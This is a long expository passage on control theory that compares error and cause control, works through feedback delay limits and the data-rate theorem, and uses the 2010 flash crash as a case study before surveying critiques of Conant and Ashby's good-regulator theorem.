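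The proof does apply to the whole history. If two regulators of the same design start from the same setting and record the same series of outcomes, they must have made the same series of responses. When no outcome repeats within a column, they must also have faced the same series of disturbances. A complete record of the errors is therefore enough to work out every disturbance and response, even if the errors soon vanish.

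Conant and Ashby describe error control as "essentially information-conserving" for this reason. They take the result from Conant's *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), which divides regulators into two types by how information flows from the disturbance to the outcome. With error control, that information survives in some form, so the entropy of the outcomes cannot fall to zero. Cause control can destroy the information completely. Conant shows that error-controlled regulators are essentially coding devices that exploit *constraints* in the sequence of disturbances, which are any regularities that make the real variety smaller than it first appears.

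In a hypothetical room, a disturbance each minute makes the temperature either 5 degrees too high or 5 degrees too low unless a regulator corrects it. The regulator measures the temperature error and adjusts its correction by that amount for the next minute, so each correction is the one that would have cancelled the previous minute's disturbance.

Suppose first that the disturbance seldom changes, with a 1% chance of switching between hot and cold each minute. After the first minute, the room will be exactly right 99% of the time and 10 degrees off 1% of the time, so the regulator reduces the average error from 5 degrees to 0.1. The disturbance supplies about 0.081 bits of new information a minute, the same figure as for each digit of Shannon's noisy telephone line. The record of errors contains exactly that information, as long runs of zeros with a 10-degree error whenever the disturbance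 switches.

If the disturbance is instead set at random each minute, as if by a coin toss, the last minute does not help predict the next, so error control has no regularity to use. The correction is right half the time and leaves the room 10 degrees off the other half. The average error is 5 degrees, the same as with no regulator, but the largest errors are twice as large.

A cause-controlled regulator that detected each switch in time could keep the room exactly right in both cases. But it would need enough channel capacity, an average of one bit a minute when the disturbance is random. Conant likewise found that the regulator's channel capacity is important in cause control.

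### Is error control inferior?

Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it can succeed only partially. They say that higher organisms evolve towards regulation that makes better use of information about causes. Fourteen years earlier, Ashby had called the error-controlled form "of the greatest importance and widest applicability" and devoted the rest of his book to it. The two judgements are compatible, since a method can be inferior in principle and still be the best available in most cases, but they would lead designers to make different choices.

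Heylighen and Joslyn grant that feedback is imperfect by definition and that feedforward could in principle be free of error, but in practice no sensor can supply complete information about every possible disturbance. In their example, an outdoor sensor detects a fall in temperature and turns on the heating just as somebody inside turns on the oven. The room overheats, and a regulator with only an outdoor sensor cannot detect the error. They argue that such mistakes, even if rare, accumulate and will eventually destroy the system unless feedback corrects them.

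Whether mistakes accumulate depends on what is being regulated. An overheated room loses its extra heat through the walls by the next day, but a water tank doesn't recover in this way. Suppose people draw 101 litres an hour from a 1,000-litre tank, while a pump refills it according to a forecast of 100 litres. The forecast is only 1% out, but the tank loses 24 litres a day and is empty in six weeks. A float valve, which responds to the water level, would prevent this without any forecast. Heylighen and Joslyn's argument is strong for variables that behave like the tank, such as debts, stocks of goods and a ship's estimated position.

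*Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty* (Faanes and Skogestad, 2003) shows that a feedforward controller designed to cancel a disturbance completely still lets through a fraction equal to the relative error in its model. If the model is 20% wrong, 20% of the disturbance gets through. If the error exceeds 100%, the result is worse than with no feedforward control.

Moderate inaccuracies in a controller's model can produce an error of 100%. In one of their cases, the controller's actions have 33% more effect than the model predicts, while the disturbance has 33% less. The controller then pushes back twice as hard as it should, which leaves an error as large as the original one but in the opposite direction.

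Unlike feedforward, the water bath's thermostat needs no accurate figure for either the flask or the heater. Suppose a cold flask that should cool the water by 10 degrees cools it by only 6.7, and the heater is a third stronger than labelled. Feedforward, set to supply 10 degrees of warming, supplies 13.3 and leaves the water 6.7 degrees too hot. With feedback, the stronger heater raises the gain from 9 to 12, and the error is 6.7/13, or about half a degree.

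Engineers rely on feedback mainly because of uncertainty. *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) gives this as the reason they use it instead of feedforward. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on process control, lists among the advantages of feedback that it acts regardless of the source of the disturbance and needs very little knowledge of the process.

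Feedforward is still valuable where engineers understand the process well. Faanes and Skogestad cite an estimate that controllers based on a plant's mass and energy balances can reduce the accumulated error fiftyfold. They also cite a proof that, even with perfect models, the best feedforward outperforms the best feedback only if the process has features such as delays or a tendency to move the wrong way at first. Without such features, an engineer can keep raising the feedback gain until the error is negligible. Error-controlled regulation is therefore inferior, as Conant and Ashby argued, but in continuous systems the practical importance of this depends mostly on delay.

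The psychologist William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour based on feedback, was harsher. In *Underpinnings of PCT; Systems Theory and PCT* (Powers, 1994), he credits Ashby with inspiring him but says that Ashby's drive for generality rested on "only a sketchy understanding of control systems". He especially objects to Ashby treating behaviour as a series of either-or packages. The objection applies to the impossibility proof, which counts separate outcomes and ignores the distances between them.

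In IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, an archive of mailing-list posts, Powers also describes a computer demonstration in which a person moves a handle to keep a cursor steady while the computer applies a disturbance that moves it. In one version, the person sees the cursor but not the disturbance. In the other, the screen hides the cursor but shows exactly how large the disturbance is. Even after a lot of practice, people's errors were about ten times as large in the second version, because they could not judge the effect of their own response well enough. The demonstration was informal, and a machine with an exact model of the handle would not have this problem.

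Most engineering combines feedforward and feedback. For example, feedforward with a 20% model error reduces a 10-degree disturbance to 2 degrees, and feedback with a gain of 9 then reduces the remaining error to 0.2 degrees. If the designer didn't anticipate the disturbance, feedforward does not reduce it, but feedback still reduces it from 10 degrees to 1.

### Trial and veto

A proportional thermostat is built on at least the knowledge that more heat makes water warmer. Ashby described a form of error control that needs even less knowledge. He preferred the name "hunt and stick" to "trial and error", because the important part is the success that ends a long series of attempts.

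The regulator receives a signal with only two values, good and bad. It keeps changing its response, at random if necessary, while the signal is bad, and stops when the signal turns good. Ashby explains that this works because connected machines can be at rest as a whole only if each part is at rest under the conditions that the others create. Since this regulator is never at rest while the signal is bad, the system can come to rest only in an acceptable state.

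Ashby's *homeostat* was a machine of this kind. It had four magnetic needles, each of which affected the others through electrical coils, and the task was to keep all four near the centre. Four switches, each with 25 positions, controlled how the needles interacted, giving 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby chose the electrical resistances at those positions from a table of random numbers. A relay kept the switches moving until the needles were stable at the centre, then cut out and left the switches in place. The machine contained no description of how the needles affected one another, and if someone altered the connections, it began searching for a stable combination again.

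A telephone exchange worked on the same principle to find a free line. Its selector tried the lines in turn and stopped at the first free one. The final outcome was the same whatever the pattern of engaged lines. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the selector's next move depended on the line it had just tried as well as on the signal. The variety appeared in the failed attempts, which only took time.

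Living things use the method too. *Closed Loop*, a journal about Powers's theory, describes the bacterium *E. coli* as the standard case. It tumbles in a random new direction sooner when conditions are getting worse and later when they are improving. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model, which seems to conflict with Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

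A regulator with so little knowledge needs more time to find an acceptable setting. If one setting in a hundred is acceptable, a random search takes a hundred attempts on average. A little organisation shortens the search. In one of Ashby's exercises, someone looks for a particular card in a shuffled pack of 52. Turning the cards over one by one takes 26.5 attempts on average, while drawing at random and putting each wrong card back takes 52. The search could also get stuck among unacceptable states, but Ashby shows that a designer can make this as unlikely as they like by giving the regulator many states and many routes between them.

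Error-controlled regulation depends entirely on the error signal. A homeostat settles with its needles near the centre because its relay stops changing the machine's settings when they are there. If the relay cut out when the needles were at the edge instead, the homeostat would settle with them at the edge just as firmly.

### When correcting errors is enough

To anticipate a disturbance, a regulator must be able to detect it and estimate both its effect and the effect of each response, so somebody must have thought of the disturbance in advance. If nobody can list all the disturbances, cause control leaves gaps that can't be found beforehand. Error control needs only a measurement of the essential variable and a response that reduces the error, so it can deal with a disturbance that no one has ever seen.

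In the earlier example, the rules of two imaginary pricing agents together raise a price by about 4% a round. A supervisor that knew neither rule and watched only the price could suspend trading once the price had moved by 20%, which would happen in the fifth round. The same 20% limit would stop the slow downward drift that occurs when agent A's margin is 0.5%, though only in the 45th round, and a spiral caused by a third agent with an unknown rule. But because the limit applies whatever the cause, it would also suspend trading when the price rose that much for a good reason, such as a real shortage.

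For this to work, five conditions have to hold, and each can fail while the others hold.

The regulator must be able to measure the error. Ashby's railway signalman in a fog knows what the disturbance is but cannot see where the trains are. Until reports arrive from the track, he has no measured deviation to correct and can only take precautions, such as stopping every train.

The error must also grow gradually enough for a response to take effect. Heylighen and Joslyn attribute the success of feedback to this continuity, which lets a sensitive thermostat start the heating when the room is only a tenth of a degree too cold. As a counterexample, they say that someone who sees a gun pointed at them should move at once instead of waiting to feel the bullet.

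Correcting errors doesn't work if the first error is fatal, even when it is slow and visible. A skydiver falls for most of a minute and can see on an altimeter that something is wrong, but nobody can learn to pack a parachute by jumping with it and adjusting the folds after each failure. The parachute has to be packed correctly before the jump, using knowledge of what causes failures or tests with a dummy.

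Some errors are survivable but permanent. If a company accidentally publishes a trade secret, it may find out within minutes and stay in business for decades, but it cannot make the information secret again. It can still correct the procedure that led to the leak, and so regulate the number of future leaks.

Finally, the regulator must correct in the right direction. When the back wheels of a car skid, the driver should steer towards the side to which the tail is sliding. Steering the other way makes the skid worse, especially if the driver reacts quickly or strongly. The right direction can be hard to work out in a system with many connections. Ashby describes two variables that shrink steadily to zero, even though an increase in either one raises the other and so seems certain to start a vicious circle. They shrink because each step passes on only half of the change. When a regulator can't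 work out the direction by reasoning, it can find it by hunt and stick, as *E. coli* does, provided that it can survive and undo its wrong guesses.

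## How fast a correction must be

Feedback can correct an error only if the error grows slowly enough relative to the delay, τ, between a deviation and the effect of the correction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* divides a control loop into sensing, deciding and intervening, each of which takes time. If figures take 40 minutes to reach a supervisor, who needs 15 minutes to decide and 5 to act, the delay is an hour. Even an instant decision would shorten it only to 45 minutes.

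### Growth during the delay

Many errors grow at a rate proportional to their size, as a rumour or an infection does at first. After a delay of τ, an error growing at rate a is e^(aτ) times as large, where e is about 2.72. For an error that doubles every ten minutes, a is about 0.069 per minute.

| Delay | Doublings | Size of the error when the correction takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 2 times the original |
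| 1 hour | 6 | 64 times |
| 3 hours | 18 | About 262,000 times |
| 1 day | 144 | About 2 × 10⁴³ times |

Nothing real could grow as much as the last row implies. A one-dollar loss that doubled every ten minutes would exceed the world's annual economic output within eight hours. Something else, such as the money running out or the system breaking, would end the growth long before a regulator with a one-day delay could act.

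Large gains in sensor sensitivity add relatively little time for correcting an error that grows exponentially. If the error grows at rate a, and the largest tolerable error is M times the smallest detectable one, the regulator has (ln M)/a to act. With M = 1,000 and a doubling time of ten minutes, it has about 100 minutes. Making the sensor a thousand times as sensitive would add about another 100 minutes, and so would halving the growth rate.

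A regulator that can stop the growth, as a circuit breaker does, only has to act within this time. One that has to keep correcting the error faces further limits, because late corrections can cause new errors.

### When late corrections cause swings

*Oscillations and temporal signalling in cells*, a work on feedback in biology, describes a person who walks towards a mark on the ground but takes some time to notice that they have reached it. The walker overshoots, turns back and overshoots again.

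The same can happen with a water tank whose level stays where it is until somebody changes it. Suppose an operator adds or drains water at a rate of 10% of the measured error per minute, but the gauge shows the level as it was τ minutes ago. If u is the error and k is the strength of the correction, here 0.1 per minute, then

du/dt = −k × u(t − τ).

The result depends only on the product kτ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes the possible results, with time scaled so that k is 1.

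| kτ | Delay for this operator | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/e, or about 0.37 | Up to 3.7 minutes | It shrinks to zero without overshooting |
| Between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57 | 3.7 to 15.7 minutes | It swings from side to side, but the swings die away |
| Above 1.57 | More than 15.7 minutes | The swings grow |

At the upper limit, each cycle takes exactly four times the delay. The operator therefore responds to the lowest level a quarter of a cycle late, when the water is already back on target. The operator is then adding water at the fastest rate, which pushes the level too high.

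A slow regulator can avoid this by correcting gently. With a delay of an hour, the operator must correct less than 2.6% of the measured error per minute to prevent growing swings, and no more than about 0.6% to prevent any overshoot. At 0.6%, removing five-sixths of an error takes about three hours, which is good enough for a tank with a slow leak but too slow for one with a fast leak.

*A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) derives the same π/2 limit and applies it to societies, where an institution's correction could cause instability by arriving too late. This application is an interpretation of the equation, and the paper does not measure k or τ for a real institution.

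Real delays also vary. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (Bernard, 2009) shows that if a loop of this kind is stable with a fixed delay, it is also stable with delays spread around the same average. Delay is less dangerous in a system that recovers by itself, such as an overheated room that loses heat through its walls. If this natural recovery is stronger than the delayed correction, no delay can make the system unstable.

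### When the error grows by itself

An error that grows by itself sets a stricter limit, because a gentle correction no longer works. Suppose that the error grows at rate a and the regulator pushes back in proportion to the error it measured τ ago:

du/dt = a × u(t) − k × u(t − τ).

The correction must be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed a. To see how long the delay can be, consider an error that changes slowly. The old reading then differs from the present error by about τ times the rate of change, so u(t − τ) is roughly u − τ × du/dt. Substituting this and rearranging gives

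(1 − kτ) × du/dt = −(k − a) × u.

The error shrinks only if kτ is less than 1. Since k has to be larger than a, aτ must also be less than 1. This argument is approximate, but an exact analysis gives the same limit on aτ.

Simple proportional feedback works only if the error grows by a factor of less than e, about 2.72, during the delay, which limits the delay to 1.44 doubling times. For an error that doubles every ten minutes, the limit is 14.4 minutes. A regulator with a one-hour delay can stabilise only errors that take more than 42 minutes to double, and one with a one-day delay only those that take more than 16.6 hours.

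A regulator whose delay is close to the limit also needs an accurate estimate of the growth rate a. With a delay of 7.2 minutes, half the limit, the correction strength k can be anywhere between 1 and about 2.5 times a. With a delay of 13 minutes, k must be between 1 and 1.17 times a, so a slightly weaker correction lets the error grow, and a slightly stronger one makes the error swing back and forth by increasing amounts.

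The two imaginary pricing agents together raise a price by about 4% a round. Simple feedback can stabilise the price only if its delay is less than about 26 rounds. This gives a supervisor nearly four weeks if the agents reprice once a day, but only about 26 seconds if they reprice every second using the same rules.

More sophisticated feedback extends the limit somewhat. A pendulum balanced upright is a standard test case because its tilt grows by itself. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) shows that a controller responding to both the pendulum's angle and how fast that angle is changing must have a delay of less than √(2l/g), where l is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre pendulum, the limit is 0.45 seconds. Someone with a delay of 0.3 seconds could not balance a pendulum shorter than about 44 cm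 this way.

Linear controllers in general also have a limit. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that, for a single error growing at rate a, no fixed linear controller can handle every delay from zero to a maximum greater than 2/a. For the error that doubles every ten minutes, 2/a is about 29 minutes, so a regulator whose delay can be anything up to an hour is still too slow.

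### Prediction as compensation for delay

In theory, a controller can compensate for any delay if it has an exact model of the process and an exact figure for the delay. It measures the error and calculates how large the error will be when the correction arrives, allowing for earlier corrections that have not yet taken effect. If an error of 1 unit doubles every ten minutes and a correction takes an hour to arrive, the controller sends a correction of 64 units.

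Small mistakes in the model or the measurement can leave large errors after the correction. If the controller overestimates the growth rate by 10%, it predicts an error of 97 units and corrects by that amount. The real error is 64 units, so the system overshoots the target by 33 units, which is 33 times the error the controller first measured. If the model is perfect but the sensor reads 1.1 units instead of 1, the correction leaves an error of 6.4 units.

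A better design cannot remove this sensitivity. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that if an error grows at rate a and feedback has a delay of τ, the controller must amplify the worst pattern of measurement noise by at least e^(aτ), the factor by which the error grows during the delay. This factor is 64 for the hour-long delay and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the day-long one.

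Leong and Doyle suggest that readers test the theory with an extendable pointer, which is harder to balance when shorter. They take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay, and their formula then gives a minimum amplification of about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and 6.5 for one of 25 cm. The minimum also depends on where the person looks. For the one-metre stick, it is about six times higher when the person watches a point halfway up the effective length instead of one near the top, because some movements of the stick barely show at the lower point.

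Prediction also cannot account for a disturbance that occurs after the last measurement. In the hour-long example, such a disturbance can grow 64-fold before any correction for it takes effect.

A slow regulator therefore needs foresight, which it can't have if the system is unpredictable. Suppose a supervisor with a delay of 18 rounds knows both pricing rules and correctly calculates that, under those rules, the price will double in that time. If agent A's operator then raises the agent's margin from 5% to 10%, the price will rise more than fourfold instead. A supervisor that could respond within two or three rounds would have little need to forecast the change.

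### How many bits the feedback needs

A fast regulator also needs enough information. In the early 2000s, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved versions of the *data-rate theorem*. If an error grows by a factor m > 1 at each step, a controller can stabilise the system only if it receives more than log₂ m bits of feedback per step.

Suppose the controller's information places the error only within a range of width w. If errors grow by a factor of m at each step, the range widens to m × w. A correction moves the range nearer to zero, but only new information can narrow it. A message of b bits can identify which of 2ᵇ equal parts of the range contains the error, which divides the width by 2ᵇ. The range therefore shrinks from step to step only if 2ᵇ is greater than m, or equivalently, if b is greater than log₂ m.

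This is closely related to the law of requisite variety. In Ashby's table game, the variety that the regulator has to block comes from the disturbances. Here, growth adds log₂ m bits of variety at every step, even without new disturbances, because differences once too small to matter become large.

Controlling the error that doubles every ten minutes takes only slightly more than one bit in that time, or six bits an hour, which a telegram could carry. For a single error, delay is therefore usually a much greater obstacle than the amount of information. The theorem also guarantees only stability, meaning that the error does not grow without limit. A controller that received seven bits once an hour would meet the condition, but every new disturbance could still grow up to 64-fold before the next message.

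The number of errors matters more, because their information requirements add up. Ashby's general could dictate 500 bits of orders a minute, or 5,000 bits in ten minutes. That is too little to stabilise 5,000 independent errors that each double in that time, even if every order took effect immediately.

Later work extends the theorem to less orderly conditions:

- **Noisy channels.** A misread bit leads to a wrong correction, and the resulting error grows until the controller discovers the mistake. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore replaces ordinary channel capacity with a stricter measure, which requires the chance that an old bit is still misread to fall quickly enough with time.
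- **Irregular messages.** *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) studies controllers that receive messages when events call for them instead of at fixed times. For a single error, the long-run rate that is sufficient equals the rate that is necessary.
- **Uncertain growth.** *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) deals with systems whose parameters the controller does not know exactly. If an error is between 99 and 101 and exactly doubles, it will next be between 198 and 202. If the growth factor could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, the range is 188 to 212, six times as wide, and the controller needs more bits to narrow it.
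- **Random growth.** *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits can be enough even when the growth factor varies at random and has no upper limit.

The last result means that a regulator with limited information can sometimes control unpredictable growth. But it still has to respond at every step, before the growth compounds.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the channel-capacity form of Ashby's law to AI agents. They advise designers to check that the communication link is adequate before trying to improve the control policy. The same advice applies to delay, because no policy can act on information that has not arrived.

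### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in roughly five minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes the official report by the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities markets. *The Five-Second Pause* (MacKenzie) adds details from the same investigation. All times are p.m., New York time.

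| Time | Event in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts an automated sale of 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | High-frequency trading programs, which have been buying, start to sell |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These programs trade more than 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases are only about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | With the price down more than 5% in four and a half minutes, the exchange's computer pauses trading |
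| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price stabilises and a recovery soon begins |
| 2:51 | The automated sale finishes |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the fall |

The selling program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other programs passed contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, and so did the program's selling target. The traders who usually stabilise the market by buying when others need to sell also had too little capacity. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of these intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the fund group wanted to sell. By 2:45:28, less than 1% of the morning's supply of buy orders remained.

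The pause came from a rule in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. The rule applies when a cascade of automatic orders would move the price beyond a preset range, which was six index points for the E-mini, or roughly half a percent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the engine executed none of them. It then set a new price by auction.

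This combination suited the problem because the price could not fall further during the pause, but information and offers could still arrive. The exchange reduced the growth rate to zero long enough for slower regulators, the potential buyers, to respond. The rule did not require a diagnosis of the cause, which took investigators about five months. A supervisor with an hour's delay would have acted after the price had recovered.

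The rule could work this quickly because it ran in the matching engine. Every E-mini trade passed through that computer, so it could detect the fall without waiting for a report and stop all trading at once without anyone's cooperation. Distance alone would have slowed an outside regulator. According to MacKenzie, a message between Chicago and the New York Stock Exchange's computers in New Jersey takes about 16 milliseconds, which is long by the standards of high-frequency trading. Setting the limit and the response in advance saved even more time, because nobody had to decide anything during the fall.

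Fast corrections by firms without this position did harm. When prices moved sharply, many trading firms halted their own trading, either automatically or by having staff press a red button. Each firm protected itself by withdrawing its orders, but trading in shares continued with hardly any buyers or sellers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent. Some of these falls came after the E-mini had begun to recover, so the pause in one market did not protect the others.

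CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back and leading to the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, and we cannot tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause. But the timing supports its account. The fall stopped when trading resumed, although the fund group still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, so the recovery did not depend on the original selling ending.

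Even if the pause caused the recovery, it worked under favourable conditions. The exchange knew which variable to watch and had foreseen this kind of cascade. Buyers had the money to return and a recent price to judge by, and exchanges could later cancel many of the absurdly priced trades. A five-second pause would have done little about a fall caused by genuine bad news, or about harm that nobody could undo.

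MacKenzie was disturbed that traders considered five seconds ample time for people to reconsider their positions. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that systems where events follow one another quickly need central control, while systems too complex for anyone at the centre to understand need local control. A system that is both fast and complex therefore needs both kinds of control at once. A single exchange was simple enough for a central rule to work, but US shares traded on about fifty venues, linked by programs that exploited price differences between them. MacKenzie notes that nobody has tested Perrow's theory very systematically. In this case, though, the central rule worked in the market where one computer handled every trade, and the worst prices occurred where no single computer did.

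## Conant and Ashby's good-regulator theorem

The Chicago exchange halted the 2010 crash without knowing its cause. This seems to conflict with the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." They believed their proof had made modelling compulsory rather than optional, so that engineers could model an airport's traffic without fear of wasting effort, and neurologists could take it as proved that the brain models its surroundings.

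The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* reassesses it for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science. Many people still accept the claim in the paper's title as proven. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness but fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model.

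Conant and Ashby proved the much weaker claim that, among the regulators that keep the outcome as constant as possible, the simplest responds to each state of the system with one fixed action.

### The setting

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system that the regulator acts on, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome. An outcome table like those in Ashby's games gives Z for each pair of state and action, but its rows are now states of the system. In the paper's example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

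Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator may act at random, so it is fully described by the probability of each action in each state. A regulator is *optimal* if no other regulator achieves a lower H(Z), the entropy of the outcome. Conant and Ashby also considered defining success as reaching a set of good outcomes, or as keeping the typical error small. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

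Suppose a keeper sets the gates of a reservoir to control the level of the river below it. Here is an outcome table with invented numbers.

| State of the system | Probability | Gates closed | Gates half open | Gates open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 1/4 | Low | Low | Normal |
| Ordinary flow | 1/2 | Normal | Normal | High |
| Storm | 1/4 | Normal | High | High |

Four keepers might run the reservoir in different ways.

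| Keeper | Drought | Ordinary flow | Storm | River below | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Closed | Closed | Always normal | 0 bits |
| B | Open | Coin toss between closed and half open | Closed | Always normal | 0 bits |
| C | Open | Closed | Coin toss between closed and half open | Normal 7/8, high 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
| D | Half open | Half open | Half open | Low 1/4, normal 1/2, high 1/4 | 1.5 bits |

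For keeper C, H(Z) is −(7/8 × log₂ 7/8 + 1/8 × log₂ 1/8) = 0.17 + 0.37 = 0.54 bits. For keeper D, it is 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Keepers A and B are both optimal because their entropy is zero, the lowest possible value.

### The proof

The main step in the proof is a lemma that, in any one state, an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. Keeper C breaks this rule in storms, when closed gates keep the river normal and half-open gates make it high. If C closed the gates in three storms out of four instead of two, the chance of a high river would fall from 1/8 to 1/16, and H(Z) would fall from 0.54 bits to 0.34. If C closed them in every storm, H(Z) would be zero.

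The general argument is the same. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes takes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂, with the labels chosen so that z₁ is at least as likely overall as z₂. Now let the regulator take r₁ slightly more often in that state and r₂ slightly less often. This moves probability from z₂ to z₁ and leaves the probabilities of all other outcomes unchanged. Because z₁ was already at least as likely as z₂, the distribution becomes less even and its entropy falls. The original regulator therefore cannot have been optimal.

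An optimal regulator may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, as keeper B does when the flow is ordinary. The last step of the proof removes this needless randomness by replacing the mix in each state with one of its actions, used every time. No outcome changes, so the new regulator is also optimal. It assigns exactly one action to each state, so its action is a function of the state.

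The proof shows that at least one optimal regulator follows a fixed rule, but not that all of them do. Keeper B is a counterexample to the title's claim about "every" good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments that some optimal regulators are not models, but say that these are all unnecessarily complex.

Their idea of simplicity considers only randomness. A keeper who used closed gates for storms and half-open gates for ordinary flow would count as no more complex than A, despite using three settings instead of two. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that a regulator without randomness may also be harder to build. If old gates tend to slip between closed and half open when the flow is ordinary, a mechanism to hold them still would add parts to the reservoir without affecting the river.

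The paper's summary makes a stronger claim than its title, that the regulator must be *isomorphic* with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one match. Keeper A closes the gates in both storms and ordinary flow, so someone who saw only the gates could recognise a drought but not tell a storm from an ordinary day. A is still a model of the river in the paper's sense, because the river's state determines what A does.

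Conant and Ashby knew the word "model" was a weak point. They looked at examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that shows only the connections, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They conceded that somebody could assert almost anything about models and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", but they thought their own case was substantial enough to deserve a theorem.

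### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly when it chooses its action, so a keeper who couldn't tell a drought from ordinary flow could not follow A's rule. Conant and Ashby say the theorem also applies to error control. But in a comment on Harwood's article, Richard Kennaway argues that it does not cover thermostats, or any other device that senses the variable it controls.

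The probabilities of the states also have to be stable. This matters when no single outcome is available in every state. Suppose the first state can end in *a* or *b*, the second in *a* or *c*, and the third in *b* or *c*. The best a regulator can do is to give the two most common states the same outcome, so its rule has to change if a different pair becomes the most common. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities to change slowly, but the regulator's rule must then change too.

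The theorem's most troubling assumption is that successful regulation means keeping outcomes constant. If a ferry is on time in calm weather, nine days in ten, and late in storms, the entropy of its arrivals is 0.47 bits. Cancelling every sailing would reduce the entropy to zero and so count as better regulation. A thermostat that held a water bath steadily at the wrong temperature would also count as optimal.

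Thobani mentions the possible defence that holding the outcome within a narrow range may be the hard part, and choosing the range a separate decision. That defence works for a thermostat with a dial, but the ferry operator cannot be punctual every day and achieves constancy only by giving up on the ferry's purpose.

The theorem would still hold under a better definition of success, but it would become almost trivial, and its proof would not need entropy. Suppose a regulator succeeds if the outcome is always in an acceptable set. Every action a successful regulator takes in a given state must then be acceptable in that state, so it can keep one action for each state and drop the rest.

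*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". Its own definition of a world model borrows the idea of an isomorphism from the 1970 paper but does not rely on the theorem.

### A model with only one state

Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every forward putt goes in. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator. Because the angle never varies, it is a constant function of the hole's location, which makes it a model of that location by Conant and Ashby's definition. But the model has only one state, which would be the same if the hole were somewhere else.

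If one action gives the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always takes that action satisfies the theorem without any information about the system. A ferry operator who cancels every sailing is a model of the weather only in this empty sense.

Thobani cites researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics who have used the theorem as proof that brains or robots need internal models. One group took it to show that the brain needs representations that let it imagine possible futures. The golfer with the fixed angle has no such representation and still putts perfectly. Thobani argues that a real model must make predictions that represent something in the system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

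The counterexample shows only that the need for a model depends on the task. Some tasks do require one. A golfer on a flat green, for example, needs to know where the hole is. The 1970 theorem does not distinguish the tasks that require a model from those that don't.

### Where the critics differ

The mathematician John Baez discussed the paper on his blog in 2016 but had trouble working out what the theorem was. He complained that the paper used basic notation in non-standard ways and did not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly, and he offered a guess at the theorem's core. A reply to him, *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), interprets one of the obscure formulas in terms of Ashby's table game. On this reading, the formula means that the regulator must answer each disturbance with a move that leads to an outcome in the goal set. That is a sensible definition of good regulation, but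 the theorem's proof uses entropy instead.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) finds the mathematics clear enough to restate but says Conant and Ashby's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects to the assumption of perfect knowledge and to the definition of a model. A regulator that observes the state directly could count as a model of it just by copying it as output.

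Wentworth begins his repair by giving the regulator evidence about the state instead of the state itself. If the evidence is enough to work out the state exactly, the original proof still applies, and an optimal regulator with no needless randomness behaves as if it first worked out the state and then chose an action based on it.

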